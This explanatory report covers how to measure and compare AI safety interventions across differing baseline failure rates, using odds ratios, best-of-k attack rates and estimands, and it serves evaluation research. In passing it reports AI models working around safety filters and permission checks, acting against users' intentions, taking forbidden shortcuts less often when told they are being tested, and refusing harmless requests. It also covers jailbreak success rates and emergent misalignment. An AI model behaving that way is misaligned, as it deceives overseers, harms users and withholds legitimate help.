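# Measuring and comparing the effects of AI safety interventions when baseline failure rates differ

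## What is compared and why the baseline matters

A safety intervention is a change to an AI model, or to the system around it, meant to reduce harmful or otherwise unwanted outputs. It may be fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before every conversation), or a filter that blocks suspect inputs or outputs. Researchers judge an intervention by counting failures with and without it.

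A failure rate that falls from 20% to 12% has fallen by 8 percentage points, or by 40%, since 8 is 40% of 20. With a single pair of rates, the choice between those figures mostly affects the impression the result makes. With several pairs that start from different levels, the choice can change the findings, because the setting where the intervention looks strongest by one figure may be where it looks weakest by the other. Much of the theory comes from medicine, which has the same problem when comparing a drug's effects across patients. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 1958 article in which Mindel Sheps asked whether to count failures or successes, and whether to compare them in absolute or relative terms.

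### How a test yields two failure rates

Researchers send the same prompts to the model twice, once without the intervention and once with it. A grader, which may be a person, a mechanical rule or another model, then decides by a stated criterion whether each output is a failure (an undesired output). The failure rate is the share of outputs that are failures. Researchers usually calculate this rate separately for each context, meaning one set of prompts or one test environment. Each context then has a baseline failure rate, p0, measured without the intervention, and a failure rate, p1, measured with it.

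When the test is a conversation, it is hard to keep the prompts the same, because the model's earlier replies become part of the prompt for its later ones. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), fine-tuned versions of a model showed less frustration after users repeatedly rejected their work, but perhaps only because they wrote more calmly and so ended up in calmer conversations. The researchers therefore gave the original model and every fine-tuned version identical conversation histories, all generated by the original. On these histories, the original misbehaved 64.7% of the time and one fine-tuned version about 48%, a drop of 16.3 points (95% interval 12.5 to 20.4). The drawback of this control is that the fine-tuned model has to continue a conversation it might never have got into by itself.

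The baseline depends on the grader's rule as much as on the prompts, because a stricter rule raises the failure rate even when the model hasn't changed. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used a language model as grader and gave it a specific description of the behaviour to look for in each environment, such as whether an AI assistant had suppressed a particular message. They reworded the instructions until the grader rarely disagreed with their own reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the developer's tests of its model Claude Fable 5.1, describes a deliberately strict rule for harmful requests. Some answers about illegal drugs counted as failures because they contained procedural detail, even though they actively discouraged use.

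### Why baselines differ

The most obvious cause of differing baselines is how strongly the prompts elicit failures. In internal use, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The model gave harmful answers to 5.33% of single harmful requests sent without a system prompt, and it responded inappropriately in 40% of long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. When an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios hid malicious instructions in material that a coding agent would read, 56.87% of its attempts succeeded. In every successful attempt, a filter had passed the request to an older model, so this baseline describes the whole system rather than Fable 5.1 alone. In another environment, where the agent operated a computer through its screen, 2 of 2,800 attacks succeeded.

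Failure rates in agent tests can differ widely even when the scenarios look alike. Järviniemi and colleagues placed 23 models in 11 environments. In one environment, Claude Haiku 4.5 served as a company's email assistant and acted against its users' intentions in 3,180 of 3,590 runs (89%). In another, it had the same role but a different opportunity to misbehave, and it did so in none of 1,448 runs.

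These baselines also depend partly on how the test is built. The first versions of the environments typically produced no failures, so the researchers rewrote them until some appeared, in some cases trying around a dozen modifications. Small changes in wording also affect the baseline. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments of a benchmark, but it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task built to tempt it. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced the rate to 7%.

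The model's starting condition also matters. *SafeTune* (2026) presents a software library for repairing models that have lost some of their safety training through later fine-tuning. Its comparison uses the same test protocol throughout, but some repair methods redo the fine-tuning from the original model while others start from the damaged one, and those starting points differ by up to 64.5 percentage points. The paper rightly warns against reading its results as a universal ranking of methods, since a repair that starts from a nearly safe model has little unsafe behavior left to remove.

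### A running example

The example used from here on is invented and has three contexts: ordinary use (A), a set of agent tasks under pressure (B), and a set of adversarial prompts, written to make the model fail (C). In each context, the model produces 1,000 outputs without the intervention and 1,000 with it. The intervention lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% in A, from 20% to 12% in B, and from 90% to 75% in C.

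Each context gives four counts: undesired and acceptable outputs without the intervention, and undesired and acceptable outputs with it. These counts form a two-by-two table, and every measure below is calculated from them.

Some of the measures require distinguishing probability from odds. A probability is the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it could have happened. Odds divide the same number by the times it did *not* happen. *What's the Risk* introduces these terms with a coin toss, where the probability of heads is one half and the odds are 1 to 1. In context C, 900 undesired outputs out of 1,000 make a probability of 0.9 and odds of 900 to 100, or 9. For rare events the two are nearly equal, as in context A, where the probability is 0.01 and the odds are 0.0101.

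The logarithm of a number is the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. This report uses the natural logarithm, whose base is about 2.718. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so equal ratios become equal differences. For example, halving a quantity lowers its natural logarithm by about 0.69, whether the quantity was large or small.

The main measures are these:

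- The absolute difference, p0 − p1, is the drop in percentage points, and it suits decisions about costs and benefits.
- The risk ratio, p1 / p0, is the failure rate with the intervention as a fraction of the rate without it.
- The relative reduction, 1 − p1 / p0, is the share of failures that disappears.
- The survival ratio, (1 − p1) / (1 − p0), is the corresponding ratio for acceptable outputs. The name is medical: it counts the patients who live.
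- The odds ratio, [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)], compares the odds of failure with and without the intervention. Its logarithm is the scale on which logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up effects.
- The per-attempt hazard ratio, log(1 − p1) / log(1 − p0), compares the risk on each try when one result stands for many equal and independent tries. Shannin and Brumback (2022), in *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, call it the cumulative hazard ratio.

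The first five require only the four counts and a pocket calculator. The table's two columns of counts list undesired outputs first and acceptable ones second. A lower odds ratio means a larger effect.

| Context | Without the intervention | With the intervention | Absolute difference | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary use | 10 / 990 | 5 / 995 | 0.5 points | 50% | 0.50 |
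| B: pressured agent tasks | 200 / 800 | 120 / 880 | 8 points | 40% | 0.55 |
| C: adversarial prompts | 900 / 100 | 750 / 250 | 15 points | 17% | 0.33 |

### Why the rankings disagree

The context in which the intervention worked best depends on the measure. From largest effect to smallest, the order is C, B, A by absolute difference; A, B, C by relative reduction; and C, A, B by odds ratio. All three orders are calculated correctly, but they differ because the measures describe different things. The absolute difference is the number of failures the intervention prevents per 100 outputs, the relative reduction is the share of existing failures it prevents, and the odds ratio is the factor by which it changes the ratio of undesired to acceptable outputs.

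The absolute difference and the relative reduction can rank interventions differently because baselines differ. The absolute difference equals the baseline rate multiplied by the relative reduction, so cutting a 1% rate by half lowers it by 0.5 percentage points, while cutting a 90% rate by a sixth lowers it by 15. The absolute difference also can't exceed the baseline. An intervention that removed every failure in A would lower the rate by only 1 point, and any drop of more than 1 point in C would be a larger absolute difference.

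The odds ratio equals the risk ratio divided by the survival ratio. In A, acceptable outputs rise from 990 to 995, a survival ratio of 1.005, so the odds ratio is almost the same as the risk ratio of 0.5. In C, acceptable outputs rise from 100 to 250, a survival ratio of 2.5, so a risk ratio of 0.83 becomes an odds ratio of 0.33. C moves from last place to first entirely because of this larger survival ratio.

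Which of two reductions in failure rate looks larger can depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or relative to the baseline. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without a system prompt and with the one used in its consumer product. With the system prompt, the failure rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47% on single harmful requests and from 40% to 6% in self-harm conversations. The second drop is about seven times as large in percentage points (34 against 4.9), while the first is slightly larger in relative terms (91% against 85%). However, the self-harm rates have margins of error of 14 and 7 points, which are too wide to establish which relative reduction is larger.

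In an example from medicine, the choice of measure changes which age group appears to have the larger gap between two countries. Shannin and Brumback compared death rates among COVID-19 patients in Italy and Mexico as of June 2020, ignoring other differences between the countries for illustration. Among patients in their forties, the rates were 0.9% in Italy and 7.5% in Mexico. Among those in their sixties, they were 10.6% and 25.3%. The gap is much larger for the younger group by the risk ratio (8.33 against 2.39) and the odds ratio, but larger for the older group by the absolute difference (14.7 points against 6.6) and the ratio of survival rates. A health ministry deciding which patients to treat first could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure it used.

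The measures can agree on which group is more affected. The same paper proves that if the risk ratio and the survival ratio identify the same group, the absolute difference, the odds ratio and the hazard ratios do too. It also reports a five-in-six chance of full agreement when the four underlying rates are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In the running example, the risk ratio and the survival ratio disagree for every pair of contexts. The risk ratio always shows the larger effect in the context with the lower baseline, and the survival ratio in the one with the higher baseline.

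Measures can agree on the order of effects without agreeing on their sizes. If an intervention has some effect and the baselines differ, the effect cannot be the same size across subgroups on every measure. Any conclusion about differences between subgroups therefore depends on the scale, as Andersen (2021) points out in *Absolute vs. relative effects*. Colnet and colleagues give the example of a blood-pressure treatment that multiplies the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6 in two groups of patients. In the moderate-risk group, where 20% would otherwise have a stroke, it prevents 8 strokes per 100 people, which matches context B. In the mild-risk group, with a baseline of 1.5%, it prevents 0.6 per 100. Whether the treatment works equally well in both groups depends on the measure used.

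All this also applies to comparisons between interventions. If A, B and C were rival interventions, each tested by a different laboratory on its own prompts, which one ranked best would depend on the column of the table. *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* describes this problem for medical treatments compared through separate trials, where the risk ratio, the absolute difference and the odds ratio "may lead to vastly different rankings".

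A statistical test does not avoid the problem, because it has to use a particular measure. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* examines a British trial of whether ultrasound scans changed how many infants with suspected hip dysplasia later needed treatment. Subgroups defined by doctors' initial level of suspicion had very different risks. A test on the risk ratio found no clear difference between the subgroups (P = 0.14), while tests on the odds ratio and the absolute difference found a clear one (P < 0.001). All three tests used the same data, but each tested a different hypothesis, namely that its own measure was equal across subgroups.

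## Fixing the two rates before choosing a measure

These measures are all calculated from p0 and p1, so none of them helps if either rate describes the wrong thing. An observed failure rate of 20% applies to one batch of outputs, but people who quote it usually mean something broader, such as how often the model would fail in use.

Statisticians call that wider quantity the estimand, and the observed rate is an estimate of it. Training material from ICH, the international body that harmonizes standards for drug trials, describes the estimand as "what is to be estimated". *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists five components of a trial's estimand: the population, the treatments, the outcome recorded, the summary measure (such as a difference or a ratio), and a plan for events that interrupt the trial. The FDA text of the ICH guideline gives patients who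 stop their assigned treatment as an example of such an event. The measure is therefore only one of the five components, and the other four have counterparts in AI testing.

### Which systems and which prompts

An intervention's name rarely makes clear which model p0 should come from. If a developer adds a safety step to a fine-tuning run, the baseline could be the model before any fine-tuning, or the model fine-tuned on the same data without the safety step. The first comparison shows whether the whole procedure made the model safer, but only the second isolates the effect of the safety step.

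Comparing agents requires holding more fixed. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) defines what is being tested as the whole configuration: the base model, the software around it, its tools and permitted actions, the prompts, the stopping rule, the checker and the budget. If an agent with the intervention also gets fewer steps per task, it has fewer chances to misbehave, so the drop in its failure rate reflects both the intervention and the lower step limit.

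A measured failure rate also depends on which prompts were sampled, so a claim about the wider population of similar prompts is more uncertain than a claim about the tested prompts alone. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions and accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) accounts for the extra uncertainty by treating the benchmark's tasks as random draws from the wider population.

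The mix of prompts also changes the measured effect, even when the model and the intervention stay the same. If a tester takes a third of the prompts from each set in the running example, ordinary use (A), the agent tasks (B) and the adversarial set (C), the failure rate falls from 37% to 29.2%, a relative reduction of 21%. If instead 98% of the prompts come from A, 1.5% from B and 0.5% from C, the rate falls from 1.73% to 1.05%, a relative reduction of 40%.

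### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains what is required to compare attack success rates fairly. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attacker obtains the undesired output. It is a failure rate, because each success for the attacker is a failure of the system's safeguards.

They begin with an imaginary drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The comparison is indisputable as a description of those patients. The claim that the new treatment is superior also assumes that the result generalizes to other patients and that three-year survival is the right test, leaving out side effects and cost. Claims that one AI system is safer than another make the same two kinds of assumption.

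Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each observed rate measures its estimand. A confidence interval can't establish either condition because it covers only sampling variation.

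An estimand in this setting must specify what counts as success, the distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. It also needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same request, and published comparisons can go badly wrong on this rule.

### One attempt or many

Their main case comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The new method had a success rate of 0.89 and the established one 0.31. For the new method, the researchers sampled 8 responses under each of 49 decoding configurations (settings that control how the model picks its next word), or 392 responses per prompt. They used a scoring model to pick the most promising response and counted the prompt as a success if the grader judged that response harmful. For the established method,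 they generated one response per prompt.

The figure of 0.31 is therefore a one-shot rate, which estimates the probability that a single output is a failure. The 0.89 is in effect a best-of-k rate, which estimates the probability that at least one of k outputs is a failure ("best" from the attacker's point of view). If a prompt produces a failure with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one failure in k attempts is

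1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01 and k = 392, this comes to 0.98. A prompt that the model handles properly 99 times out of 100 would almost certainly count as a success for the attacker. The new method may still be stronger, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established method 392 attempts as well.

To separate the effect of the settings from that of repeated sampling, they also drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 prompts under every configuration, and added two higher temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). On the 13B model, the average one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. The 7B model followed this pattern less closely because its one-shot rate rose more clearly.

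An average can stay flat while the best-of-k rate climbs because the average doesn't reflect how failures are spread over prompts. Suppose two of ten prompts always produce a failure and the other eight never do. The one-shot rate is 0.2, and so is the best-of-49 rate, since repetition changes nothing. If all ten prompts instead produce a failure a fifth of the time, the one-shot rate is still 0.2, but the best-of-49 rate is above 0.9999. The effect in the experiment was milder. At higher temperatures, the failure probability fell for many prompts, while more prompts moved from practically zero to slightly above it, which is often enough to produce at least one failure in 49 attempts.

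Giving the baseline fewer attempts than the attacks can also distort the comparison. Chu and colleagues allowed each of 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline sent the plain request only once. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 0.31 and the best method's was 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, the success rate was 0.83. The two teams used different graders, so the remaining gap is hard to interpret, but most of the best method's apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

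The same arithmetic applies to safety interventions. The table below shows the running example recalculated for ten attempts per prompt, assuming that all prompts within a context have the same failure probability and that attempts are independent.

| Context | At least one failure in ten, without the intervention | At least one failure in ten, with it | Absolute difference | Relative reduction |
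|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary use | 9.6% | 4.9% | 4.7 points | 49% |
| B: pressured agent tasks | 89.3% | 72.1% | 17.1 points | 19% |
| C: adversarial prompts | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With one attempt, C had the largest absolute difference, at 15 points. With ten it has the smallest, because an attacker who can try ten times almost always gets through, with or without the intervention. Both versions are valid, and the choice depends on whether the attacker of concern gets one try or ten. Under these assumptions, the per-attempt hazard ratio is the same for any number of attempts. The rates with and without the intervention must use the same number of attempts. Comparing B's one-shot rate without the intervention, 20%, with its best-of-10 rate with the intervention, 72.1%, would make a helpful intervention look very harmful.

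Readers can't always tell from a label which rate a paper used. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used for two calculations. In one, a request counts as a success if any of several attack variants works on it. In the other, researchers compute each variant's success rate over all requests and report the highest. If two variants each work on a different half of the requests, the first calculation gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

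### What counts as a failure

The validity of a measured failure rate depends partly on whether the prompts can produce the failure at all. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI providers' usage policies, and the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the political category against OpenAI's policy. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and would not violate it for two. Many of the requests only asked whether the model could do something and didn't ask it to do so. An intervention that lowers a failure rate measured this way may mostly be teaching the model to refuse harmless questions.

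Some test sets count a refusal as a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists eight widely used suites, including XSTest, which uses 250 safe prompts to measure how often a model refuses when it shouldn't. An intervention that makes a model more cautious could lower its failure rate on harmful requests and raise it on XSTest.

Comparing failure rates between categories of harm is similarly risky because prompt writers have no common scale of difficulty, so one category may get much harder prompts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such comparisons when the prompts in each category follow the distribution of real requests, because the rates then describe what happens in use.

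Even with suitable prompts, the grader can make mistakes, and its error rate can differ between systems. The evaluator must also decide what to do with outputs that are neither failures nor acceptable answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and counted those below 30 as misaligned. Before calculating the rate, it excluded incoherent answers, answers that were mostly code, and answers the grader had marked as refusals instead of scoring.

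Excluding refusals from the failure rate can hide an effect. Suppose a model gives 100 misaligned answers in 1,000, a rate of 10%. An intervention turns 40 of the misaligned answers and 360 of the acceptable ones into refusals. Of the 600 answers left, 60 are misaligned, so the rate is still 10%, although the number of misaligned answers has fallen by 40%. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how much the 360 needless refusals matter, and the evaluator should decide how much they matter before seeing the results.

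### How the context can change the verdict

Dubiński and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave on unrelated questions too. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, developers add a system prompt that asks for the bad behavior or makes it seem reasonable, then remove it when they test or deploy the model. They hope the model will associate the behavior with the prompt and behave well without it.

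In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset containing 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, among about 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained without inoculation gave misaligned answers to 11% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with 2% for models trained with an inoculation prompt about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might. Both rates come from tests without a system prompt, and they give a relative reduction of 82%. With some system prompts, however, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 13% of the time.

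Comparing 13% with 11% doesn't show that inoculation backfired, because the 11% comes from tests without a system prompt. The right baseline is the rate for models trained without inoculation under the same prompts that produced the 13%, which Dubiński and colleagues don't report for this experiment. In a related experiment with a different inoculation prompt, models trained without inoculation misbehaved between 3% and 19% of the time, depending on the system prompt. A rate of 13% would be a reduction of about a third from a baseline of 19%, but more than a fourfold increase from a baseline of 3%. The rise from 2% to 13% does show that the inoculated models' good behavior depends on the context, but measuring the effect of inoculation requires comparing them with models trained without it in the same context.

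The paper reports all four rates for some other outcomes. In the sister experiment, the researchers also asked the models their name and counted the answers containing "Hitler". In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code written by a different model. The inoculated version of that training data included a statement that the code was for teaching, and the researchers used a similar statement as the cue in testing.

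| Outcome and context | Without inoculation | With inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Calls itself Hitler, no system prompt | 31% | almost 0% |
| Calls itself Hitler, inoculation prompt present | 0% | almost 100% |
| Misaligned answers after training on insecure code, plain questions | 57.7% | 0.2% |
| Misaligned answers after training on insecure code, questions with a teaching cue | 64.1% | 8.0% |

The first two rows show a real reversal, because inoculation nearly eliminates the behavior in one context and creates it in the other. (These rates describe inoculation when it works, since the analysis leaves out one training run in ten, in which inoculation had failed even without a system prompt.) The last two rows show no reversal. Although the cue raises the inoculated models' rate from 0.2% to 8.0%, inoculation still removes 88% of the misaligned answers in that context. Dubiński and colleagues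 also say that such interventions may still be worth using, provided developers know that a clean result on standard questions doesn't rule out failures elsewhere.

A follow-up on smaller models uses a different baseline. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 7B models on harmful advice with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." On average, the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Kwon and colleagues plot these rates beside those of the original Qwen model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. That comparison helps judge whether the finished model is worse than the original, but it doesn't show how much inoculation helped. That requires a comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same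 harmful advice without the inoculation prompt.

Even when two models are tested on identical prompts, they can differ in how much those prompts depart from the ones they were trained on. Riché and nielsrolf (2026) warn in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that results are easy to misread when this change isn't controlled, especially when the intervention itself alters it. An inoculated model is trained with a special system prompt and tested without it, while its comparison model may see no such change. Some of the apparent benefit could come from the change alone. How much this matters depends on the estimand. The measured reduction can still be used to answer how often the model will fail for users who never send anything like the training prompt, but not whether the model has unlearned the behavior.

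### What to write down before computing

- **Systems:** the exact model and settings behind each rate, and every difference between the two.
- **Prompts:** their source, the share that comes from each context, and whether the claim extends beyond them.
- **Attempts:** how many outputs each prompt gets, and whether the rate counts every output or asks if any of them failed.
- **Failures:** the grader's rule, and what happens to refusals and unusable outputs.
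- **Contexts:** where both systems will run, including at least one context that resembles the training data.

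## Computing the absolute difference and using it for decisions

The absolute difference, p0 − p1, is 0.5 points in ordinary use (A), 8 in the agent tasks (B) and 15 on the adversarial prompts (C). Medical statisticians call it the risk difference. It can be computed for every study, even one with no failures in either group (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical trials). The risk ratio and the odds ratio can't be computed when the baseline is zero, because that would mean dividing by zero.

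### The standard error

The standard error describes how far an estimate would typically stray from the true value if researchers repeated the test on fresh samples. With n0 outputs without the intervention and n1 with it, the standard error of the absolute difference is

√[ p0(1 − p0)/n0 + p1(1 − p1)/n1 ].

In B the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88/1,000) = 0.0163, or 1.6 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives an approximate 95% interval of 4.8 to 11.2 points. In C the interval runs from 11.7 to 18.3 points. In A the standard error is 0.39 points, nearly as large as the effect, and the interval runs from −0.3 to 1.3 points. That interval includes zero, so ten failures against five, in 1,000 outputs each, is too little evidence to be sure that the intervention helped in A.

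The formula is right only if all the outputs are independent, and AI tests often break that condition. When both systems answer the same n prompts once each, the results come in pairs, and the standard error becomes

√[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n,

where b counts the prompts on which only the original system failed and c those on which only the modified one did. Suppose that in A the intervention repaired five failures and caused none. The standard error then drops to 0.22 points. If it repaired all ten and caused five new ones on other prompts, the standard error stays at 0.39, although the failure rates are the same in both cases.

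Repeated outputs from one prompt usually have the opposite effect, and counting them as independent then makes the standard error too small. Higgins and colleagues describe the equivalent mistake in fertility trials, where researchers count treatment cycles instead of women. If B's 1,000 outputs per system came from 100 prompts with ten outputs each, and all ten outputs from a prompt always had the same result, they would carry no more information than 100 outputs, one per prompt. The unpaired formula would then give a standard error of 5.2 points, and the interval around the 8-point drop would include zero.

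The simple interval is also unreliable when failures are few. *Risk Difference Meta-analysis*, a guide to the statistics program StatsDirect, gives a 1985 method that tests candidate values of the difference and keeps those it doesn't reject. In A, this method raises the upper limit only from about 1.3 points to 1.4, but the correction is larger when counts are low.

Readers can recover the standard error of a published result by dividing the width of its 95% interval by 3.92. For example, the 16.3-point drop in misbehavior on identical conversation histories has an interval of 12.5 to 20.4, which gives a standard error of about 2 points.

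### Outputs per failure prevented

The reciprocal of the absolute difference, 1/(p0 − p1), is the number of outputs the intervention must cover to prevent one failure on average. It is 200 in A, 12.5 in B and 6.7 in C. Doctors call this the number needed to treat. *NNTs and NNHs* (Root and Smeeth, 2017) illustrates it with statins, which cut the risk of heart attacks and similar events by about 20% across a wide range of patients. For someone with a ten-year risk of 1%, that is a drop of 0.2 percentage points, so doctors must treat 500 such people for ten years to prevent one event. For people with a ten-year risk of 20%, they must treat 25.

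The number gives only the net effect, so an intervention with a figure of 200 might stop one failure in every 200 outputs and cause none, or it might stop two and cause one. Root and Smeeth stress that the figure is specific to a particular population and period of treatment, and that nobody should use it to compare treatments when the baseline risks differ. In AI tests, the figure also depends on the number of attempts. If an attacker gets ten tries at each prompt in C instead of one, the number of prompts the intervention must cover to prevent one success rises from 6.7 to about a million.

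The reciprocal is also hard to interpret when the effect is uncertain, because it is infinite when an intervention has no effect. A's interval runs from one failure prevented per 80 outputs, through infinity, to one failure *added* per 390. Averaging reciprocals is misleading too. The mean of 200, 12.5 and 6.7 is 73, but the mean absolute difference across the three contexts is 7.8 points, or about 13 outputs per failure prevented. Root and Smeeth note that lay people have trouble interpreting the reciprocal, and that a plain count such as "five fewer per 100" serves the same purpose. The plain count is the better choice for most reports on AI systems.

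### From a rate to expected harm

Multiplying the absolute difference by the number of outputs in deployment gives the expected number of failures prevented. With one output per conversation, that is 5,000 fewer failures in a million conversations in A and 150 fewer in a thousand conversations in C. The effect per output is thirty times larger in C, but the intervention prevents more failures in A because A has a thousand times as many conversations. The same multiplication scales the uncertainty, so the result for A could be anywhere from about 2,600 extra failures to 12,600 fewer.

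Failures also differ in how much damage they do. A rough figure for harm avoided is

outputs × absolute difference × average harm per failure.

With the traffic above, C deserves priority only if a failure in C does more than 33 times as much harm as a failure in A. That may well be true if A's failures are rude replies and C's are usable instructions for a cyberattack.

Putting numbers on severity is the weakest step. Anthropic has proposed a draft severity scale for jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards) in cybersecurity. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, and each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Using the level numbers as weights would therefore understate the differences between levels, but "several times" is too vague to give exact weights. If C's failures were two levels above A's and each level meant five times the harm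 of the one below, C's failures would weigh 25 times as much as A's, and A would still rank first. At six times the harm per level, they would weigh 36 times as much, and C would rank first. When a decision depends on a guess like that, it is more honest to publish the break-even figure of 33 and let readers judge.

### Weighing prevented failures against needless refusals

A common drawback of interventions is that the model refuses harmless requests. Suppose the intervention adds 10 needless refusals per 1,000 outputs in every context, an increase of one percentage point.

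| Context | Failures prevented per 1,000 outputs | Needless refusals added per 1,000 outputs | Refusals per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary use | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| B: pressured agent tasks | 80 | 10 | 0.13 |
| C: adversarial prompts | 150 | 10 | 0.07 |

The intervention does more good than harm in A only if a failure is more than twice as bad as a needless refusal, but in C it does so even if a refusal is ten times as bad as a failure. Ranking the two by relative reduction (50% in A, 17% in C) would put A first, and relative reductions can't be used in this calculation without the baselines. For this reason, Higgins and colleagues recommend absolute measures for weighing benefit against harm.

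Using published figures takes an extra step, because developers usually measure failures on harmful prompts and needless refusals on harmless ones. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The 0.38% must mean percentage points, since the company describes its newer system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop. The 81.6-point drop in jailbreak success is over 200 times as large as the rise in refusals, but the two figures apply to different requests.

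The number of harmless queries refused per attack stopped depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak attempt like those in the test, a million requests would contain 100 of them. The filters would stop about 82 that would otherwise succeed and refuse about 3,800 harmless queries, or 47 refusals per attack stopped. If one request in 100 were an attack, there would be fewer than half as many refusals as attacks stopped. With one attack in 10,000 requests, the newer system's refusal rate would lower the ratio from 47 to about six, even if that system blocked no more attacks than the old one.

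Severe enough harm can justify far worse ratios. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model. It knew this would hurt many legitimate users, but accepted that because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a later update that cut these diversions by about 85%. The absolute reduction depends on the starting rate. An 85% cut prevents 8,500 diversions per million queries if the baseline is 1%, and 85,000 if it is 10%. A diverted user still gets an answer from the weaker model, so each diversion does less harm than a refusal.

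### Why a large drop may say little about the intervention

The absolute difference is useful for decisions because it depends on the baseline failure rate, but this also makes it a poor description of the intervention itself. The reduction can't exceed the baseline, and an intervention that halved every failure rate would produce a difference of 0.5 percentage points in A, 10 in B and 45 in C.

Applying a drop measured in one context to another can give impossible results. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a treatment that lowers risk by 10 percentage points in one study. Applied to patients whose risk is 7%, the same drop would give a risk of −3%. Similarly, subtracting C's 15-point drop from A's 1% baseline would give −14%.

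Test designers can therefore make almost any working intervention look impressive by choosing prompts that provoke failure. They often have good reasons for choosing such prompts, since a test on which every model does well can't show improvement. OpenAI built one set of tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around conversations its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average production traffic. For another set, it used attacks that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models were bound to do badly, which leaves their successor more room to improve. Multiplying the drop in failure rate on tests like these by the volume of real traffic would greatly overstate the number of failures prevented.

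### The Automated Alignment Agent

All these limits come up in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which describes the Automated Alignment Agent, an automated system for repairing safety failures in language models. The system starts from one example of bad behavior, identifies the kinds of query that provoke it, generates harmful queries of each kind along with harmless look-alikes, and fine-tunes the model on these queries mixed with ordinary training data. *A3* tests the system on three failures of a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user objects), political bias (taking a side), and nested jailbreaks (combining several simple jailbreaks in one query).

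They report the safety failure rate on harmful queries alongside the false positive rate, which is how often the model is overly defensive on harmless ones. They aimed for a failure rate below 5%, with at most a 1% loss on general ability tests and as few false positives as possible. They plot the pairs of rates for the original model, the fine-tuned versions and some rival models, both on queries like those in training and on kinds of query held out from training.

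This format supports some conclusions without any measure of effect. On the held-out sycophancy queries, the fine-tuned model had a failure rate of 5.3% and a false positive rate of 1.1%. A version of the method that put 20 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model had rates of 35% and 2.3%. Fine-tuning produced lower rates of both errors, so it performed better however one weighs failures against false positives. It is less clear whether fine-tuning met the 5% goal on these queries. The system produced 50 to 60 kinds of query per failure, with 20 harmful queries each, and held out about a tenth of the kinds. The held-out set therefore had 100 to 120 harmful queries, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points.

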